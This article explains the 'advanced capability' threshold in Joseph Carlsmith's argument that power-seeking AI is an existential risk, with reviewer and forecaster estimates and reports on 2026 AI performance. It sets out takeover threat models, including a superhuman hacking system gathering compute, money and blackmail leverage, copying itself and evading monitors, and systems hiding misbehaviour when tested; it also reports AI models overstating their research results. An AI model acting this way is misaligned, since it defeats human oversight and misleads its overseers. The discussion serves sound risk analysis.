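# "Advanced capability" in Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk

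## What does "advanced capability" mean, and what argument is it part of?

An AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defined the term this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Advanced capability is one of three properties that together mark out the AI systems he thinks could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

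Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021, and it came out as a preprint in June 2022. He wanted to reconstruct what he saw as the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI. He laid it out as a chain of premises and gave each a credence (a subjective probability that a claim is true), hoping to make disagreement more productive. Overall, he estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, then raised that to more than 10% in a note added in May 2022. In a March 2022 talk for Harvard Effective Altruism, he presented the material more modestly, as "the basic case, as I see it". He later cut the report to less than half its length for Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), a volume on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

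### The six premises

Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. In plain words:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for Advanced, Planning and Strategically aware.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
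4. Some deployed APS systems will run into situations where they do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects. Carlsmith's benchmark is more than $1 trillion of damage between them, in 2021 dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Advanced capability appears by name only in the timelines premise, which concerns what will be possible by 2070. But the later premises are all about APS systems or what they do, so the whole argument depends on the definition. Carlsmith focuses on the middle four premises and says little about timelines beyond a few data points and his own estimate of about 65%. The exact date does not matter much. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

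### Power, planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents in a given environment achieve many different objectives. Examples include money, computing resources, and influence over people. An AI system that plans well might therefore have reason to seek power even if its objective has nothing to do with power.

Carlsmith's argument centres on misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system actively tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. He compares this with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread and has no strategy for defeating the cleanup crew, whereas a capable power-seeking system would have a strategy for defeating efforts to stop it. The outcome he fears is disempowerment, in which nearly all humans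 collectively and permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or many.

Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes rate well. An AI system must do something close enough to this that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way, even if it doesn't literally do so internally. Carlsmith does not require a planner to maximise expected utility, have a simple or long-term objective, or pursue anything when it has no task. A system that can only answer questions can qualify, and so can a collection of parts none of which plans on its own.

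A planner has strategic awareness if the models it uses to make plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware planner could answer these about as well as humans can, and would also use that knowledge when making plans.

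Carlsmith defines strategic awareness as something only an agentic planner can have, so a system that does not plan cannot be strategically aware in his sense, however much it knows about politics or power. A system could, however, have advanced capability without planning anything.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Some set of tasks" is the most permissive phrase in the definition, since a system need not be good at everything, or even at most things. Carlsmith's sample tasks are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and social persuasion and manipulation. Excelling at one of these seems to be enough, because the definition sets no minimum number of tasks. The kind of task matters, though. Superhuman skill at Go or at multiplying large numbers doesn't qualify, because that skill alone wouldn't give a person much influence over the world.

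Carlsmith's comparison is with "the best humans", so a system that only matched a typical software engineer or political consultant would not meet the standard, even if it were useful and cheap. He does not specify whether the best humans work alone or in teams, or with what tools, and he acknowledges that the standard is imprecise.

The phrase "significant power in today's world" ties the list of tasks to present conditions. A hacking system that has never been connected to a real network holds no power, but it could still have advanced capability, because hacking at that level is the sort of thing that grants power. Carlsmith notes that the link between performance and power can shift dramatically as technology and society change, so the list of tasks can change too.

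Two more conditions are easy to miss because Carlsmith omits them from the premise in his introduction and adds them only when he defines his terms.

An AI system with advanced capability can consist of many smaller systems interacting. For example, one model might search software for flaws, a second might write code to exploit them, and a third might decide which network to attack next. Even if none of them could beat the best human hackers alone, the three together might, and Carlsmith would count the combination. Checking whether AI has crossed the threshold therefore requires looking at combinations of systems as well as individual ones.

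The other condition, that the system be enough to almost fully automate the tasks in question, rules out a lot of impressive software. A program that helps a chemist work three times as fast has not automated chemistry, because the chemist still does part of the work. Beating experts at one step of a job is not sufficient either. A model might spot a certain class of software flaw better than anyone alive and still need people to choose targets, break into systems and avoid detection. Whether such a model has advanced capability depends on whether the task is "finding flaws" or "hacking", and Carlsmith's examples are all of the broader kind.

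The definition seems mostly unchanged in the report's shorter version. *Summary* (rileyharris, 2023), a digest of that version that Carlsmith gave feedback on at the digest author's request, gives the same three properties and the same comparison with the best humans. Its sample tasks are those of the original introduction, which leaves out hacking. It doesn't mention near-full automation or systems made of smaller ones, and it drops the phrase about significant power. The digest is weak evidence of Carlsmith's own wording, because it compresses heavily and also draws on the longer version, but it shows how easily the qualifications are lost in retelling. The passage Carlsmith chose to quote from the shorter version's conclusion uses "powerful AI agents" in place of the three-part definition.

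### Why the bar is lower than AGI or superintelligence

Carlsmith goes through four existing terms he could have used instead and explains why each doesn't suit his purpose.

In 2016, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Disempowerment would certainly be such a transition, so the term describes the outcome Carlsmith is trying to forecast, but he needs a name for what might cause it. Some people define transformation by economic growth, but Carlsmith sees no reason why AI would have to push growth to any particular rate before it could disempower anyone.

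Carlsmith distinguishes at least three uses of "human-level AI". It can mean one system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human, or one system that can do anything a given human can do (which leaves open whether that human is average or exceptional). It can also mean a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers the last. "Superintelligence" is a more demanding term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book of that name, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest.

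Carlsmith has the most trouble with the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Some writers use it to mean human-level AI, others a human-like ability to learn, and others a particular way of building AI systems. He says some people just mean "you know, the big AI thing". He also thinks the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow" AI blurs the difference between being able to learn a task and being able to do it.

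Advanced capability requires less breadth than any of these. A system that surpassed everyone at military strategy but could not write a passable recipe would have it. Carlsmith describes the alternatives as stronger conditions, which is plainly right for superintelligence and for the automation of nearly all work. This is less clear for some looser uses of "human-level", because a machine that could do whatever an average person can do would be very general but would not outperform the best humans at anything.

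Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold for advanced capability low. The definition is meant to pick out systems whose power-seeking, in aggregate, would be worth taking seriously as a route to disempowerment. He would rather include some harmless systems than miss dangerous ones, so he errs towards "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for risk. Systems below the threshold are probably not the kind of threat he has in mind, but some APS systems might not be very threatening either, even in aggregate, and he asks readers to remember this when they assign probabilities. He has not come across a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

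A low bar for advanced capability makes the timelines premise easier to satisfy, but it leaves more for the later premises to establish, especially the premise that power-seeking will grow until humans lose control. Someone who thinks that a superhuman hacker could never take over the world can accept that APS systems will exist and disagree with a later premise.

For readers who want a stricter standard, Carlsmith favours a level of automation at which unaided machines can perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. His preferred sense of "human-level AI" is nearly identical. This standard is broader than the main definition and also includes cost, which his argument otherwise covers by requiring that APS systems be financially feasible. He does not think the threats require a level this high, but he concedes in a footnote that the broad intuition behind his report,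 that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, may need fuller automation of human thinking than advanced capability implies. Some readers may find the general worry persuasive because humans so thoroughly dominate other species, but that reasoning may not cover every system that meets the main definition.

Bostrom's book contains an earlier list much like Carlsmith's. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Most of these have a counterpart among Carlsmith's tasks. Intelligence amplification, an AI's skill at improving its own intelligence, does not, which fits Carlsmith's stated intention to put less weight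 on "recursive self-improvement" than some earlier writers had. A bigger difference is that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so a system could be a better hacker than any person who has ever lived and still fall far short of his threshold.

The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Carlsmith is sympathetic, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. His definition avoids part of the problem because it starts from tasks that grant power and never mentions intelligence. But how much power a skill grants still depends partly on what everyone else does once they notice it. One of the guide's readers worried about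 a trading program good enough to gather trillions of dollars, and another replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single actor become that dominant.

### Four systems tested against the definitions

The table applies the three properties to a Go-playing program, a program that predicts protein structures, one that writes business plans and does nothing else, and an imagined agent that carries out network intrusions from start to finish better than the best human hackers. Bold entries are Carlsmith's own verdicts. The others come from applying his definitions, and he might dispute some.

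| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | APS system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No: Go grants little power | **Yes** | **No** | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | Probably not: it automates one step of research | No | No | No |
| Business-plan writer | Only if its output amounts to nearly full automation of business strategy | **No** | No | No |
| Expert hacking agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on its models of the world | Only if strategically aware |

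DeepMind's AlphaGo is a clear case of planning without the other properties in Carlsmith's argument. It beat the best human Go players and chose its moves by looking ahead with a model of the game, but that model covered only the game.

The protein predictor is harder to classify. It may do something that no biologist can do unaided, and scientific research is on Carlsmith's list, but it automates only one step of that research. People still decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions. The entry would change to yes if structure prediction itself counted as a task that grants significant power, and Carlsmith's wording does not settle whether it does. The answer on planning is clearer, because he gives classifying proteins, a related task, as an example of work that does not seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at 2021 performance levels.

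The business-plan writer produces a plan, perhaps an excellent one, but it is not a planner in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't produce the plan to promote any objective of its own and never carries it out. Carlsmith explicitly excludes this kind of system. Since only planners can have strategic awareness, the program lacks that too, even if its text discusses corporate power with great insight.

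The hacking agent is the only one of the four that might be an APS system. Whether it is one depends on what it understands about the world and how it uses that understanding, which can't be determined from its success rate. Its model of the world might cover only networks, passwords and software flaws. In that case it is like AlphaGo, planning within a narrow domain, though a more dangerous one. If it also understands that the machines it breaks into could run more copies of itself, or that the people watching it could switch it off, and it uses that understanding when deciding what to do next, it has all three properties.

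## What does advanced capability add to planning and strategic awareness?

Planning and strategic awareness make it more likely that an AI system will notice how useful power is and act on that. Advanced capability makes it plausible that the resulting behaviour would disempower humans. These roles overlap somewhat, because a system's capability also affects whether seeking power is a sensible plan for it.

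### Instrumental convergence

The instrumental convergence hypothesis links planning to power. Carlsmith's version concerns an APS system that sometimes misbehaves because of problems with its objectives. If some of that misbehaviour involves strategically aware planning, then by default the system will also seek power in unintended ways in some possible circumstances. This is because a planner with a good enough model of the world can work out that power would help with almost any objective. Such a system might try to stay in operation, keep its objectives unchanged, improve its own thinking, develop technology or acquire resources.

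Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. He imagines an AI system that should send electricity to two towns but supplies only one of them during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but the system isn't seeking power unless it does something like hack into extra computers or resist correction. Training might reliably produce systems that never consider such plans. He suspects this would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore that.

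Some rudimentary evidence for the hypothesis comes from an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. The agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. But nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour, and it isn't clear how much planning it involved.

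### Taking away one property at a time

Without advanced capability, a system might seek power but be bad at getting it. For example, it might try to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the lab would notice and shut it down. Such failures could still do harm, but people could probably correct and learn from them.

Without strategic awareness, an expert hacking agent might still do enormous damage in pursuit of a bad objective. It might even seize resources within computer networks, as the hide-and-seek agents did with blocks and ramps, but its plans wouldn't account for the people who could switch it off.

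An advanced system without planning would also lack strategic awareness, leaving it a powerful tool. People could misuse it, and it could fail disastrously, but it could do only as much harm as its existing power allowed, and it wouldn't try to keep that power when people intervened.

### How capability changes the incentive

Having some incentive to seek power is not the same as having enough incentive to do it. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in earlier work. An AI system has to compare its best plan for seeking power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes:

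- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would gain.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- **Satisfaction:** how good the alternative is by its own standards.

He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. If *p* is the chance of success, seeking power is the better plan when:

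*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose ambition and failure aversion are both 100, inhibition is 20 and satisfaction is 10. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is −10, so the system does not seek power. With a 90% chance, it is 62, so the system seeks power, although its objectives haven't changed. Similarly, the original report notes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

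The argument is simplest for an AI system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little risk of failing, and it could probably find a way to take over that its inhibitions allow. But advanced capability requires far less than this. For a system merely better than the best humans at one important task, the incentives depend much more on the details.

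In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a related conclusion more formally. He models an agent moving through a branching sequence of choices and chance events, and considers what it would do if its goals were random. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no notion of power of this kind can rank every pair of options. For example, an agent choosing between money and computing time might prefer either, depending on its goals. Near-absolute power is different because it puts almost every outcome within reach. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of getting that much power.

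A high chance of success may still not be enough to make an agent seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it, and can pursue some power without wanting a catastrophic amount. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people don't find world domination appealing. In the formula, raising *p* makes little difference when ambition is low.

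Thorstad also expects capability to reduce some kinds of misalignment. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), describes a "wise fool" problem, in which writers imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so.

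Carlsmith already expects capable systems to understand what people want, but he is concerned about whether they will pursue it for its own sake. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about that. But Thorstad is right that disempowerment requires much worse misalignment than a slightly mistaken goal. Advanced capability makes severe misalignment more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that severe misalignment will occur.

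### Will capable systems also be planners?

Carlsmith assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities. His incentives premise therefore depends on whether they will do so using systems that also plan and have strategic awareness (APS systems). Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to require either. Developers might also avoid APS systems because of the risks, or because such systems might deserve moral concern. Carlsmith expects many other kinds of AI to exist alongside any APS systems, and thinks the APS systems might not be very important.

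Carlsmith offers three reasons to expect APS systems, and he gives the most weight to their usefulness. Planning is especially helpful in complex, unfamiliar situations that offer few chances for trial and error, which are common in business, science and war. Strategic awareness helps a system deal with other agents and recognise ways to achieve its objectives. Carlsmith would find it very reassuring if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for any of the tasks people care about.

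Available techniques might also favour APS systems. Developers often lack the data to train a separate system for each job, so the most efficient approach may be to train a broadly informed agent that can learn new tasks quickly. Training on large amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. Carlsmith counts these pressures as incentives in a broad sense. For example, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would pay more for ones that don't burn.

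Planning and strategic awareness might also emerge as by-products of making a system more sophisticated. A system trained only to predict text could learn to plan internally because planning helps it predict, and its designers might not be able to tell that it was planning.

Carlsmith is cautious about this because his impression is that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task from the abilities humans use. The self-driving cars of 2021, for instance, had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving might have seemed to require. By 2025, however, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents met many of the planning and motivation conditions for power-seeking. He also thought that AI companies were aiming for most of these conditions, because a good AI employee would need to meet them.

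A company might try to avoid APS systems by dividing the work among simpler ones. Carlsmith's example is a CEO's long-term planning. One component could predict how a plan would affect earnings, and another could generate plans that score well on that prediction. A third could predict whether human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the plan into tasks for other systems. No single component would need to aim at increasing the company's earnings, but the combined system would do so, and it would count as a strategically aware planner.

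Modular design still has advantages, because people can do some of the work. If human judges replaced the component that predicts their verdicts, they could block bad plans, and the system would no longer fully automate the CEO's planning. This helps only if the judges actually constrain the system. As AI gets faster and more sophisticated, companies may also feel pressure to remove the people who slow it down.

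### Capability and oversight

Greater capability makes it harder to predict what a system will do. Engineers can rely on bridges partly because they understand the physics, but a system that thinks better than humans in some domain may consider options that no human would. Carlsmith suspects that such a system might remain hard to predict even if researchers understood its internal workings.

Weaker systems also have more reason to cooperate, because they would struggle to gain power, keep it or make good use of it. Carlsmith compares this with hiring a contractor called Bob, who only wants money for himself. The arrangement works because his employer pays him and doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages theft. But Bob may be able to reach the account anyway if he gets better at hacking, and the law deters him less if he gets better at avoiding detection.

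Advanced capability also makes people more eager to deploy a system. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than humans and will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Even people who knew the chimps might seize power in some circumstances would find it hard not to use them during a pandemic, or when a rival was already using them.

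Visible failures in early systems, which Carlsmith calls "warning shots", could alert people to the danger. A weak system might tell an obvious lie or make a clumsy attempt to escape a test environment. A more capable one would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so the number of visible failures could fall even if the underlying problem remained. Training could contribute, since penalising lies might only teach a system to avoid the lies people can detect.

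Something similar can happen without any planning. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from replicating too quickly. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication during the test. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to pass it some of the time.

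A decline in visible misbehaviour could therefore mean either that systems have become safer or that they have become better at hiding it, so Carlsmith's view is difficult to test by counting incidents. But methods of detection could improve too, perhaps with help from other AI systems, which may make it possible to tell the two apart.

### Why narrow skill can be enough

A system that excels at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than one that excels at all of them, and might be about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised systems can also perform better, just as the best cameras are better than the one in a phone. But people carry phones because one device is convenient, and general AI systems have similar advantages. They can adapt when a job changes, and one personal assistant is easier to manage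 than separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel. A well-coordinated group of specialists may also end up acting like a general agent.

A specialised system can still pose a risk, because some skills are dangerous on their own. It might spread by hacking into computers, use scientific skill to design a virus, or swing an election by manipulating people. This is partly why Carlsmith's threshold requires so little breadth of skill.

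The danger a system poses also depends on whether it seeks power through a skill it excels at. Carlsmith observes that a great hacker who writes poorly is less threatening when seeking power through journalism than through hacking. A system could have all three APS properties and still pose little danger if it pursued power only in ways it was bad at.

### A system superhuman only at hacking

A hypothetical APS system is better than the best human hackers but no better than an ordinary person at anything else. Its objectives are flawed, and it realises that more power would help it achieve them. The table covers five things it might need, taken from Carlsmith's longer list. The possible ways to stop it are mostly illustrative.

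| Need | What hacking might provide | What it would still lack | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Access to some monitoring systems | A way to hide large-scale activity from everyone | Independent monitoring |
| Computing resources | Other people's machines | Secure, lasting control of hardware | Owners disconnect the machines |
| Money | Stolen funds | A safe way to keep and spend large sums | Banks freeze accounts |
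| Human labour | Money for wages, or secrets for blackmail | Unusual skill at persuasion | People refuse or report it |
| Physical infrastructure | Control of automated equipment | Control of equipment that needs human operators | Operators disconnect it or take over manually |

The best time to stop the system would be during testing, when its developers have the most control. After that, its success would depend on the cyber defences of the time, which might also use AI. If it copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, removing it could be very difficult.

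A system that is exceptional only at hacking could conceivably cause more than $1 trillion of damage, the benchmark in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Permanently disempowering humanity would be much harder. The system would need to turn its access to computers into lasting control over people and physical resources, or benefit from the actions of other AI systems with different skills. It could try to improve its own abilities, but that might require computing power, data and slow real-world experiments.

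The outcome would also depend on how much of the economy was already automated. A superhuman hacker could disrupt a lot but build very little if factories, laboratories and weapons still needed people to run them. With those automated, it could gain control of much of what it lacked through hacking alone.

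## How likely were such systems judged to be, and has AI reached the threshold?

Carlsmith didn't estimate the probability of advanced capability on its own. He gave a 65% probability that full APS systems would be feasible by 2070, so his probability for advanced capability alone should be at least that high.

### Where the 65% came from

The number is a personal judgement, informed by investigations at Open Philanthropy and by other people's forecasts. Carlsmith lists a few of these:

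- A 2020 model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, put more than 65% on "transformative AI" by 2070.
- In April 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was a 54% chance of "human-machine intelligent parity" by 2040. The median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.
- In 2017, the median AI expert put more than 30%, or more than 50%, on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The answer depended on how the survey put the question. Asked about the "full automation of labor" by the same year, experts said 3% or 10%. Carlsmith points out the inconsistency and gives the exact numbers little weight.

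None of these forecasts is about APS systems. Most concern AI with much broader abilities, which is a reason for Carlsmith's estimate to be higher. But an APS system also has to plan and understand its strategic situation, which is a reason for it to be lower, and he doesn't explain how he weighed the two. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident".

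### From 65% to 5%

Carlsmith multiplies his credences in the six premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith estimates a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises, such as power-seeking by a system that falls short of the APS definition. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

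In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his total estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Even certainty about the timelines premise would have raised the total only to about 8%, so he had probably become more worried about at least one other premise. In November 2025, when he moved to the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

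For anyone who thinks APS systems are already feasible, the first factor becomes 1 and the rest multiply to 0.079, or about 8%. But there are good reasons to change the other factors as well.

Every premise has the same 2070 deadline. If APS systems first become feasible in 2069, there is hardly any time for a trillion-dollar failure, let alone the disempowerment of humanity, whereas feasibility in 2026 leaves 44 years. Early arrival also leaves less time to learn how to align them, and Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment premise reflects his view that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Both considerations raise the total above 8%. But if people use APS systems for many years and see little misaligned power-seeking, the probabilities of the later premises should fall.

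### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of the report, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their probabilities.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% |
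| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | More than 77% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Unclear: above 99%, or above 0.99% | Less than 0.001% |

The median of the eleven clear timelines figures is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's. But you can infer almost nothing about how worried someone is from their timelines estimate. Thorstad's and Soares's estimates of whether APS systems will be feasible are only ten points apart, yet their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than three million.

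They disagree about what happens afterwards. Thorstad put 0.1% on the alignment premise and 0.5% on trillion-dollar failures growing into disempowerment. Soares put 95% on a premise similar to the alignment one, and 95% on catastrophe if people deploy misaligned APS systems. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible, Soares's overall estimate would rise to about 90%, while Thorstad's would still be a tiny fraction of 1%.

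Timelines matter far more for Wallace. His 2% estimate is low mainly because he thought APS systems unlikely by 2070, and his other estimates multiply to about 17%. He may not accept 17% as the risk if such systems are built, though, because he suspected that working out how to build them is closely tied to understanding their goals. If so, learning that someone had built one should also change his view of alignment.

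### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also funded a survey by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. In September 2022, twenty-one of them, including ten AI experts, answered nearly the same questions as the reviewers. They worked alone at first. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. It collected final answers in May 2023.

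| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 (median) | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

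The medians for the premises don't multiply to the medians in the last row, because forecasters also gave their overall estimates directly.

Individual answers on timelines ranged from 5% to about 92%. The median rose by 12.5 percentage points between the two rounds, but it isn't clear why, because in the meantime the forecasters had talked to each other, new people had joined, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

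The final group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI. These answers are consistent because the threshold for APS systems is lower, though Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions justified so large a gap. The gap suggests that the forecasters took the lower threshold seriously. Like Thorstad, they mostly accepted that APS systems would arrive and doubted the later steps of the argument.

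### Does the AI of late 2026 qualify?

AI has reached the threshold for advanced capability on a loose reading of Carlsmith's definition. On a strict reading, nobody has publicly shown that it has done so for any of his sample tasks, although hacking comes close. The answers differ because the definition combines a comparison with the best humans and a requirement for nearly full automation, and AI can meet one without the other.

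| Task | Does AI beat the best humans? | Does it nearly fully automate the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | At some mathematical problems | No |
| Hacking | Perhaps | In a simulated network without defenders |
| Engineering and paid work | At some coding tasks | No |
| Persuasion | It has beaten ordinary people | Within a single conversation |
| Strategy | Not shown outside games | No |

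#### Scientific research

The best case for superhuman research ability comes from mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The first result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about the length of paths between the corners of high-dimensional shapes. The disproof, which Gil Kalai also covers in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026), passed the proof checker Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the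 same month. The world's best mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades without solving them.

But mathematics is only one part of research, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, argues that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much of research isn't like that.

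In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested AI models on a whole research project. At the research group Epoch AI, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training AI models that matched the gains from a recent human invention, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that invention. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

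Neither model came close. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models also repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments, which made lucky results look like progress, and their write-ups overstated the work's originality. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of the research carefully, which is a long way from full automation.

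Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. This suggests that models are still limited both in coming up with ideas and in carrying them out.

The test covers only one invention and uses a human project known to have worked as the comparison. A good researcher given the same budget and a single attempt might also have failed. The test is therefore better evidence about automation than about whether AI can beat the best human researchers.

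#### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then built harder simulations, and by December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

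The network was a serious test because the models had to find their own way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers had reviewed its security and hadn't planted any way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Carlsmith's premise requires systems to be financially feasible, and cost is clearly no obstacle for this task.

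The conditions did favour the models. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. Those safeguards matter a lot for what a member of the public could do with these models, but not for Carlsmith's question, which is about what people can build.

The result shows nearly full automation of one big part of hacking, breaking into a well-built network and taking it over. It doesn't show that a model could do this while skilled defenders were trying to find and remove it. Nor does a perfect score prove that the models are better than the best human hackers, who might do the same.

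#### Engineering and paid work

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, which leaves almost no room for improvement. But Clark describes AI as speeding up the people who still do AI research.

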